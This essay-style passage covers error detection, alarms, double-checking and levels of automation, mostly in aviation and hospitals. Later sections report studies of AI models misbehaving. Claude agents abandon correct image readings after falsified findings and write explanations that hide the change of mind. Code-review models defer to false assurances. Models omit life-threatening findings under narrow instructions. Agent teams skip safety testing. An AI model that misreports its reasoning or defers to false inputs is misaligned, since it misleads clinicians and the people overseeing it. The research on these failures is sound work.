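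A check on effects requires a definition of acceptable results, and it can catch any type of error that leads to an unacceptable one. Wiener thinks that if the crew bound for Miami had kept Texas in their route, the computer would probably have warned them that they had too little fuel. The warning would have caught the error, but only through its effect on fuel. A detour to a wrong point 50 miles off the route might have used too little extra fuel to trigger the warning.

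The crew caught the error themselves because their map display showed the route turning sharply west. Wiener calls this an "error-evident" display. It shows the effect of an entry, and the pilots compare that with what they know, in this case that Texas is not on the way to Miami. Crews of some other aircraft, which had the same flight computer but no map, would have needed another way to notice the error. Bainbridge points out that people controlling a process by hand often see the results of their errors within seconds and correct them, but they can make the same errors when setting up automatic equipment and get no such feedback.

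Some alarms monitor the state of the system rather than the operator's actions. They require only a definition of the normal state, so they can catch equipment faults as well as human errors. After two A320s flew too low and slow to recover, Airbus added an alarm based on speed, deceleration, engine thrust and the angle of the wings to the air. Such alarms are particularly useful for lapses, where the operator forgets to do something and there is no action to check. For example, many airliners sound a warning if the pilots start the take-off without setting the flaps.

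Alarms may also sound late, or all at once, as about 100 did at Three Mile Island. Automation can keep alarms from detecting a fault by compensating for it, as it did on a Boeing 747 whose crew, by Wiener's account, did not notice a gradual loss of engine power. Like Bainbridge, Wiener wants operators to be told when the automation is compensating more than usual.

Bainbridge also asks who will notice when the alarm itself stops working. In August 1987 the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit without having set the flaps. The take-off warning had no electrical power and did not sound, and the aircraft crashed. Bainbridge recommends putting alarms on alarms where necessary and designing automatic systems to fail obviously.

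None of these checks can reliably detect that a pilot has entered 3,000 when it should have been 8,000, at least until the aircraft descends too far. A program needs information about what the pilot is trying to do to catch the error earlier.

### The error-tolerant interface

In 1987 Rouse and Morris published a design for an error-tolerant interface, meant to keep people's inevitable errors from doing harm. Rouse summarised the logic in a 1988 chapter for the National Research Council, *The Human Role in Advanced Manufacturing Systems*. The interface would work roughly as follows for the pilot cleared to 8,000 feet.

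1. The computer starts from a plan, here a descent to 8,000 feet, and the actions that the plan requires.
2. It records what the pilot actually does.
3. It compares the two, looking for actions that are missing, wrong or inconsistent with the plan.
4. It combines this with information about the pilot's intentions, since a departure from the plan may be deliberate.
5. It can then carry out some or all of the plan itself, to make up for an error or for a pilot who has too much to do.
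6. It adjusts how closely it monitors and how much it does to the pilot's intentions and priorities and to the resources available.

How much this design can catch depends largely on where the computer gets the plan. If it uses the air traffic controller's message, it can flag an entry of 3,000 whether the pilot's finger slipped or the pilot misheard. If it infers the plan from the pilot's actions, it may treat 3,000 as the plan. Similarly, if a crew follows every step in order but shuts down the wrong engine, their actions will look consistent, and the computer might even help them finish. It can catch this mistake only if it has its own evidence about which engine is damaged.

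A later NASA program, the Crew Activity Tracking System, instead bases its predictions of pilots' actions on the current situation. *Detecting and Simulating Pilot Errors for Safety Enhancement* (Callantine, 2003) describes the program's model of the correct ways to fly a Boeing 757, which specifies the conditions for each activity. For example, when the altitude selected on the autopilot panel doesn't match the clearance, the program predicts that the pilot will dial in a new one.

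The program then compares the pilot's actions with its predictions. If a predicted action hasn't happened when a timer runs out, it signals a possible omission. If the pilot turns the correct dial to the wrong value, it reports that separately. It accepts any valid method, so descending in an unusual autopilot mode doesn't trigger an alert, and it sometimes waits for more data before judging an action. This largely answers Bainbridge's objection to checking sequences, but someone has to put every valid method into the model. Callantine was still working on how the program could recognise harmless actions, such as a pilot browsing through pages on the flight computer.

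The program identified an actual crew error in data from a NASA research aircraft, which shows that the method can work but not how often. It also needs complete and accurate data. Research simulators can send it each clearance electronically, but it would have trouble on an aircraft whose crew receives clearances only by voice, because the controller's instruction of 8,000 would be missing from its data. If a sensor is faulty, the program will use the same false readings as the pilot.

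Other researchers built on the same idea. In *GT-COMET*, Palmer, Chappell and colleagues (2000) proposed a system that treats mismatches between an operator's actions and a model's predictions as potential errors, and helps the operator correct them before they have serious consequences. In *Management of Multiple Tasks*, Chou and Funk wanted an interface that reminds pilots of tasks they have not begun. They attributed 11 of the 28 task management errors in 14 accident reports to tasks started too early, too late, wrongly or not at all.

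*Design of a human-error-tolerant interface using fuzzy logic* (Beka Be Nguema, Kolski and colleagues, 2000) reports a small trial in France with less encouraging results on how people use such an interface. Five experts in human-machine systems had to keep water leaving a simulated cooling system between 20 and 30°C while sorting shapes by size. Each temperature adjustment had to succeed within 20 seconds. The interface could offer advice, or take over if an expert had not succeeded after 13 seconds. The experts could choose how much help to accept.

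The experts made an average of 12.8 successful adjustments out of 20 without the interface and 16 with it. However, one expert accounted for the whole improvement, going from 3 to 20 by handing the temperature task over to the computer completely. The other four made a total of 61 without the interface and 60 with it. Some didn't think they needed help or asked for it too late, and some found that the advice took too long to read. Everyone also did the task without the interface first, so practice could have contributed to any gains.

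The computer working alone made all 20 adjustments, which raises the question of why it needed an operator. Bainbridge pointed out that if a person only carries out a computer's instructions, the computer might as well act directly. An interface that can identify the right action in every situation can replace the operator, but without that ability it will sometimes warn against a correct action. Beka Be Nguema and colleagues accept that their interface would be ineffective in a completely new situation, where operators are most likely to need help.

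### Why good detectors give mostly false warnings

Even a very accurate detector can give mostly false warnings if errors are rare. Suppose operators make one error in every 1,000 actions, and a program flags 95% of errors and only 1% of correct actions. In a million actions, there are 1,000 errors and 999,000 correct actions:

True warnings: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False warnings: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

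Share of warnings that are true: 950 ÷ 10,940 ≈ 9%

The program wrongly flags only 1% of correct actions, but correct actions outnumber errors 999 to 1. Even if it flagged every error, still only about 9% of its warnings would be true. Cutting the false flags from 1% to 0.1% of correct actions would help much more than catching more errors. It would leave 999 false warnings per million actions and raise the share of true warnings to about 49%.

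Designers can also raise the share of warnings that are true by checking only situations where errors are likely. THERP gives an experienced operator under moderately high stress a 0.015 chance of choosing the wrong control from a group of identical ones. If the same detector checked only those choices, about 59% of its warnings would be true. If engineers then improved the panel and the chance of error fell to 0.0025, the true share would drop to about 19%. Operators might well think the detector had got worse, even though they were making far fewer errors.

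Even a true warning may not be useful, because people notice many of their own errors within moments. A program that waited a few seconds before warning a pilot about a wrong entry could avoid interrupting a correction already under way. But waiting removes many true warnings, so a larger share of the remaining warnings will be false unless it removes false ones too. In some systems, a few seconds is also too long to wait.

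### What false warnings do to people

In 1985, Robert Sorkin and David Woods modelled an alarm and the person who monitors it as two detectors working together. The alarm selects the events that need attention, and the person decides whether something is really wrong. They argued that the best threshold for the alarm on its own may not be the best for the pair, because a sensitive alarm gives the person more to check.

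Suppose the operators in the example have time to investigate only 2,000 warnings. The original detector gives them 10,940, so if they pick at random they will find about 174 of the 1,000 errors. A stricter detector that flags only 80% of errors and 0.1% of correct actions gives 1,799 warnings. The operators can investigate all of these and find 800 errors, more than four times as many, even though the stricter detector flags fewer of the errors.

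People don't always respond sensibly to warnings, even when they have time. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues on alarms that were often false, about nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. An alarm that was right a quarter of the time got a response about a quarter of the time. This is rarely the best policy, because by the comparison described earlier, such an alarm is worth checking either every time or not at all. Even if only 9% of warnings are true, the chance of an error after a warning is 9% rather than the usual 0.1%, so a quick check will often be worthwhile.

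Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when a warning appears, and reliance means relaxing when none does. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed problems should mainly reduce reliance, as people learn when the system can be wrong. Skitka's students, who missed 41% of the events their aid failed to flag, were relying too much on the absence of warnings. In *Lessons Learned from Pilot Errors Using Automated Systems in Advanced Technology Aircraft*, Nelson, Byers and colleagues saw something similar in incident reports, where pilots seemed to have left the autopilot to watch for altitude deviations.

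If compliance (responding to an alarm) and reliance (trusting that all is well when no alarm sounds) were fully separate, designers could make alarms very sensitive and accept that people would respond to them less readily. Stephen Dixon and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 32 students, who tracked a target while an automatic aid watched for system failures. An aid that missed failures seemed to affect only reliance, as expected. But an aid that gave false alarms affected both, and hurt overall performance more. One explanation is that false alarms are easy to notice and make people doubt the whole system, even when it is silent.

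Evidence from real air traffic control suggests that frequent false alarms don't always lead operators to ignore true ones. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts warning US controllers of possible collisions, and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers can check an alert against the aircraft on their screens, whereas someone who has only the alarm has to guess. The researchers did not assign false alerts to centres at random, so other differences between the centres could have hidden some harm from false alerts.

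Early ground-proximity warnings, which tell pilots they are about to fly into terrain, also had a high rate of false alarms. Crews were sometimes unsure which of several conditions had set off the warning. Wiener still judged these warnings highly effective overall. A crew can usually respond by climbing, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while ignoring a true warning can kill everyone on board. People may put up with many false alarms from a system like this, but probably not from one that interrupts them over minor matters all day.

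### Barcodes on hospital medication

Giving medication is one of the clearest examples of this problem, because the correct action is already written down. In many hospitals, a nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match the order. The computer therefore makes the comparison with the original order that the nurses in Barker's study did not make.

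Eric Poon and colleagues (2010) studied the introduction of barcodes at a large hospital in Boston, where observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. On units without the system, 11.5% of doses involved an error other than wrong timing, compared with 6.8% on units with it. The share of doses with such an error that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The study was not a randomised trial, and the hospital introduced electronic medication records at the same time, so the barcodes may not account for the whole reduction. But the fall of about 40% in non-timing errors is large, and it's plausible because the check addresses these errors so directly.

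A barcode system cannot detect that a physician ordered the wrong drug, because it treats the order as correct. It also works only if the nurse scans the right objects. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2008) found 15 kinds of workaround in hospitals that used barcodes. For example, some staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes to carts or door frames so they could scan them without going to the bed. Nurses overrode warnings for about 10% of medications.

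Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes, including unreadable barcodes, dead batteries, lost wireless connections and drugs that had no barcode. A nurse whose scanner fails still has to treat the patient. Once staff have a workaround, they can also use it when the scanner is working, and the computer will then record a check that never took place.

### An AI model that reviews clinicians' decisions

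Diagnosis is harder to check than medication, because nobody has written down the correct answer. In 2025 Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a program that used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes at each stage of a visit. After each review, the program showed a green, yellow or red signal (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal. They had to open and acknowledge a red one, but could then carry on without changing anything.

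Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the program. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the program. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which means one diagnostic error was avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error was avoided in every 14.

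These figures imply that clinicians without the program made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Warnings are much more likely to be correct when errors are this common. If half of all actions were errors, about 99% of the warnings from the detector in the earlier example would be correct, compared with 9% when one action in 1,000 was an error. We can't assume that a similar program would do as well in a hospital or cockpit where serious errors are rare.

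The physicians also rated the same written records that the program read, so a clinician who responded to a warning by writing fuller notes could score better without treating the patient differently. Errors in taking the patient's history fell most, by 32%, as we would expect if better notes explain part of the result. But clinicians with the program also prescribed fewer inappropriate medications, which is harder to explain by better notes alone.

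In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so this measure might miss a real benefit. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the program's advice actively caused harm. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the records, so an independent replication would be useful.

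### What made clinicians heed the warnings

Penda had good evidence that accurate advice is not enough. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version of the tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases and rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding, but clinicians often didn't act on correct advice.

The new version ran automatically, and Penda changed it repeatedly in response to how clinicians used it. At first it gave too many red warnings about details missing from the patient's history. Penda relaxed the threshold for these warnings but kept the red warning for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In testing, a software fault also meant that when a clinician dismissed one warning, the program checked the next section before the clinician had finished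 writing it and gave another warning.

The timing of warnings also mattered. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Instead, the program ran a check each time the clinician finished a section of the record and moved on. When heavy use slowed it down, engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since better advice would not have helped if it came too late. The green signal was useful too, because without it clinicians had waited in case a warning was still coming.

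These improvements still did not get clinicians to act on most of the serious warnings. Penda measured how often visits ended with a red warning unresolved, both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for clinicians whose visits the program reviewed without showing them the results. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among those who could see the warnings.

Penda then coached clinicians personally, had respected colleagues at each clinic explain how they used the program, and discussed real cases in which a warning had improved care. It also showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medication, so coaches asked them to write during the visit. The rate of unresolved warnings fell substantially, and the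 program's effect on errors grew.

Penda did not test these changes separately, so we don't know which of them worked. Clinicians also had more practice by then, which could have helped on its own. Because the other group had neither the program nor this coaching, the study measures the combined effect of both. A clinic that bought the software and did nothing else might get a result closer to the first month's.

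Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also risks encouraging them to change the record just to clear a warning, even when they think the program is wrong. Over the study, the share of visits that triggered a red warning in the first place fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors, but the clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. Directly observing a sample of consultations would help show how much of the improvement reached patients.

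## How much does a second checker add?

A common response to errors is to have someone else check the work. If two checkers each miss one error in ten, it seems that together they should miss only one in a hundred:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

This holds only if the second checker is no worse at catching errors the first one missed than at catching other errors. Usually the second checker is worse, because whatever misled the first, such as a smudged label, tends to mislead the second too. THERP allows for the same dependence between the steps of a job.

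In an example from Swain and Guttmann, an operator has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and the system works if either valve is open. If the chance of forgetting each valve is 0.01 and the two errors are independent, the chance of forgetting both is 0.0001. But if an operator who forgets one always forgets the other, the chance is 0.01, a hundred times higher. When one person checks another's work, Swain and Guttmann think complete dependence is unlikely, but they call full independence "most unusual".

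### The arithmetic of dependence

THERP has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the formulas for the chance of a second failure after a first. In these formulas, N is the chance that the second checker misses an error if the two are independent. The last two columns show the results for two checkers who each miss one error in ten.

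| Dependence | Second checker's chance of missing what the first missed | If N = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At low dependence, the second checker in effect repeats the first one's failure in 1 case out of 20 and works independently in the other 19. At high dependence, the second checker repeats the failure in half of cases, so even someone who would never miss anything alone misses half of what the first checker missed. A more independent second checker therefore helps much more than a more skilled one.

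Dependence also matters more when the checkers are good. If each misses one error in 100, independent checkers would both miss one in 10,000. Low dependence raises this to about six in 10,000.

The timing of a check can limit its value too. Suppose a technician tests a back-up generator every week and has a 1% chance of leaving it switched off, and an inspector who checks it immediately afterwards has a 10% chance of missing the error. The generator is then unavailable 0.1% of the time. Swain and Guttmann consider adding another check four days later that would catch 95% of the remaining errors. This check would reduce the generator's downtime by only 38%, because the generator would already have been off for four days when someone found the error.

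Analysts have to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Swain and Guttmann ignore cases where one failure makes the next less likely, such as when two workers are rivals, because they think such cases are rare in nuclear plants.

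According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the weights in the formulas, and analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Swain told Boring that THERP's data tables were "not written in stone" and was disappointed that researchers had done so little to improve them.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights from errors by student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Across their eight listed pairs of actions, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%, while THERP uses 5% for low dependence and 14% for moderate dependence. Yang and Park's estimates are probably too high. They assumed that without dependence a student would fail the second action only once in 1,000 times, but students failed the first action in 6% to 33% of trials. If the true rate without dependence was also that high for the second action, much of the apparent dependence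 would disappear. Each estimate also rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and the students were doing consecutive tasks, not checking each other. The formulas are therefore better for showing how quickly the benefit of a second check can shrink than for predicting how many errors will get through.

### Two people checking the same thing

Skitka describes an experiment that compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs on her simulated flying task. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring the gauges and map. The pilot also tracked the target and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot did multiplication problems.

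On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the automatic aid failed to flag, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If people working alone missed about 31% of the unflagged events, two independent watchers should have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. With this many crews, a difference that large would probably have shown up, although the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The arithmetic problems may also have made the co-pilots less useful than real ones. A parallel NASA study found the same kinds of error in two-person crews of pilots, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

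Reminders did not make the second person an effective checker. Telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced the wrong instructions that crews followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but crews missed just as many events that the aid did not flag.

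Pairs may have done no better for several reasons. They shared information, so a wrong message reached both people at once. Both also knew that the aid was usually right, so they had similar expectations. And each could leave the checking to the other. Psychologists use the term social loafing for people making less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The crew experiment can't show how much each reason contributed.

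Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, whose rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of these. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out a dose instead of letting the second nurse calculate it. Errors were not significantly less common when the required double check was done than when it was missing or incomplete. They were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it, perhaps because nurses took these checks more seriously, or because more careful nurses chose to do them.

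A small randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) was more encouraging. Nurses caught a wrong vial in 54% of cases with a single check and in every case with a double check. They caught a wrong dose for the patient's weight in 9% of cases with a single check and 33% with a double check, though this difference could be due to chance. Two people can therefore catch more errors than one, but nurses who double-checked still missed two-thirds of the dose errors.

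### AI models that see a wrong answer

AI models can check far more work than people can, but they often start from another system's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models looking for security flaws in code notice when that output is wrong. The models received notes in the style of an automatic code analyser. Some notes listed a missing safeguard as present, and others listed an existing safeguard as missing. The models could disprove both kinds of note by reading the code.

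False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a later test of seven other models, false assurances lowered the scores of four by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. They sometimes increased it, because the model looked for the safeguard that was reported missing and found it.

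In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually recognise a false assurance, but often didn't check. But one model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a pilot with four Claude models acting as AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task over several steps. Each agent answered yes-or-no questions about medical images, then received a false finding, either from an analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only the questions each model first answered correctly.

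| Model | Switched to the wrong answer: tool | Switched to the wrong answer: radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 may have resisted the tool by ignoring it rather than by judging its findings well, since it gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, so it never saw some of the false findings. The radiologist's claim also arrived in a different format, so the models may have responded to the format rather than to the supposed expert. Roy and colleagues used only 20 questions instead of the planned 251, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

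The agents' explanations also hid their changes of mind. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally domed diaphragm. After the false claim, it reported that the dome was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Anyone who read only the second report would think two readers had found the same problem in the image.

### Dangers outside the assigned task

Checkers can also miss the same danger because they are all looking for something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to the image.

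Shin gave AI models 64 written radiology cases, each with a nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned it.

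Adding more copies of the same model would not have helped under that last instruction, because the instruction itself caused the omission. The checkers' failures were completely dependent, even though every checker was capable of reporting the danger. Newer models may do better. Shin also tested a flagship model that tended to report dangers despite a narrow instruction.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

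When several people could deal with a problem, each may feel less responsible for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), participants heard what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too.

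In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for something similar in teams of AI agents. In one task, a manager agent and eight coder agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both goals, so the share of cases it caught partly reflected which goal the agents favoured.

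Programs built by a team of copies of the Claude model Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A model's general ability and its result on one task were therefore both poor guides to how safely a team of its copies would work.

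Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete sepsis program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. Across models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random and the AI model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

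Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Asking the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system made little difference. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to appoint one coder as safety lead and write a safety specification for the whole team. The lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams of every model back to about the level of a single agent. Appointing a lead without the specification worked less consistently, and the specification alone helped only modestly.

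Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a team needs both awareness of the overall safety goal and the authority to act on it. A reviewer who can only request changes to one module has limited authority over the finished program. But catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients at greater cost, so some of the improvement came from different priorities. All the agents were Claude models. The results also don't show that a safety lead would catch more errors of every kind.

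### What makes a second check worth having?

A second check is most useful when whatever misled the first checker can't mislead the second. One way to achieve this is to give the second checker different information. For example, a controller knows the clearance that a pilot has misheard, and a barcode system compares the drug with the original order. Medication errors fell at the Boston hospital that introduced barcodes, which is good field evidence for this, though not proof.

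Checking by a different method can also help. Swain and Guttmann imagine someone checking the sums on a tax return. Using judgement rather than measurements, they assign high dependence if the person adds a column in the same direction again, but low dependence if the person starts from the other end. With N = 0.1, changing direction would reduce the chance of missing the same error again from 55% to 14.5%. Some dependence remains because a badly written 3 can look like an 8 from either direction. Waiting a day makes the second addition almost independent of the first, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

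Liu and Gao tested a separate checking step with AI. A model checked each of the analyser's claims against the code, and the results went to the model looking for flaws. In a test on new code, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found despite false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the share rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify at first seemed to help more, raising the share from 64% to 82%, but on other code it rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports a separate step more than a reminder, even when the same model does both jobs, but only one model showed a clear benefit.

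Shin tested a second AI process that had a broader task, which was to look for anything important in the case. It restored every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. The result is promising, but the test was small. A checker that misses 10% of findings would still catch 24 in a row about 8% of the time.

The third approach is to hide the first answer from the second checker. There is strong evidence that seeing a wrong answer does harm. In a mammography experiment that Roy and colleagues cite, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of cases correctly when an AI suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The evidence that hiding the answer improves results overall is weaker, because hiding it also removes the help of correct answers. The newcomer who suspected the right valve at Three Mile Island is only one case, and the children's hospital had too few independent checks to show how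 well they work.

A second checker can still be swayed by the other answer after forming its own opinion. Roy and colleagues' agents had already answered correctly when they received the false finding, but many gave up their answer. In Liu and Gao's study, having a model examine the code before seeing the notes improved its performance against false assurances by only about 5 points. Recording both answers separately and then comparing them is probably safer. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but someone still has to decide which.

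## Who should have the final say when operator and automation disagree?

Designers have to decide in advance whether the pilot or the computer prevails when they disagree, because the aircraft keeps moving in the meantime. A checker who disagrees with a colleague, by contrast, can often stop the work until someone finds out who is right. The designers' decision has to cover what happens if the pilot does nothing and if the pilot and the computer act against each other. Giving the pilot the final say achieves little if the pilot doesn't know about the disagreement or has no time to act on it.

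### From advice to action without appeal

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described ten levels of automation as part of a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Most researchers now use the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
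|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it |
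| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator |

The operator can say no at both level 5 and level 6, but silence has opposite effects. Suppose an operator overlooks 100 of every 1,000 recommendations and judges the rest correctly, and that 95% of the recommendations are right. If the computer needs consent, 95 necessary actions don't happen. If it needs only the absence of a veto, those 95 happen, but so do five wrong ones. The veto system is therefore better unless a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that no action was needed when the recommendation was wrong.)

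Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split automation into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. An ordinary autopilot flies to the altitude the pilot chooses, while an airliner's collision-avoidance system chooses a manoeuvre for the pilot to fly. They advised designers to judge a level of automation first by its effects on people, such as workload and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

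In their reply to a commentary by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that levels-of-automation models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels also don't show how easily an operator can undo an action the computer has already begun. Two systems that act first and inform the operator afterwards can both be at level 7, even if one has an off switch within reach and the other has none.

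### How much time is there?

Bainbridge bases the choice between human and automatic control on how fast a failure develops. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, the automatic system should do it. But nobody can shut down an aircraft in flight, so the operator or the automation has to stabilise it. Operators can do this if they can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

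Some failures take only a few seconds and give no warning. Bainbridge's example is a pressurised water reactor. A process that can fail this way needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Operators can sometimes "buy time" in failures that fall between these extremes, with responses practised until they need almost no thought. Bainbridge says this requires operators to practise often in a realistic simulator, and designers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response takes more separate actions than the operator has time for, the machine should do some of them.

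The rule is useful because it doesn't depend on whether people or computers are better in general. But it can be hard to judge how much time an operator really has. The crew of Air France 447, for example, had more than four minutes and never recognised the stall. The rule also assumes that the automatic response is reliable, so it gives less guidance when the automation itself causes the emergency.

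### The case for the pilot's command

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), NASA researcher Charles Billings starts from the premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, so the pilot must be in command. Pilots must be involved and informed to command an aircraft, so designers have to make automation predictable and let pilots know what it is doing.

The accident record supports this position in practice. Billings cites accidents in which the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances, including those of an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore. In other accidents, warning devices failed. Designers can't foresee every such case, and a pilot who can overrule the system at least has a chance to save the aircraft.

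Billings was not opposed to automation. He noted that accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen during ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft. He also credited ground-proximity warnings, which leave the manoeuvre to the pilot, with much of the sharp fall in crashes into terrain.

Pilots' responsibility for a flight doesn't settle who should have the final say, because a society can also hold a manufacturer responsible for what its system does. There is good reason not to blame pilots for things they couldn't control, but that doesn't show that fewer people die when pilots can overrule the automation. A better argument for giving pilots the final say is that they sometimes have information the automation lacks. The strength of that argument depends on how often this happens and how often pilots overrule automation that is right.

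Microsoft takes a position close to Billings's in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers the company's own AI models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown.

### The case for automatic protection

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so the US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS.

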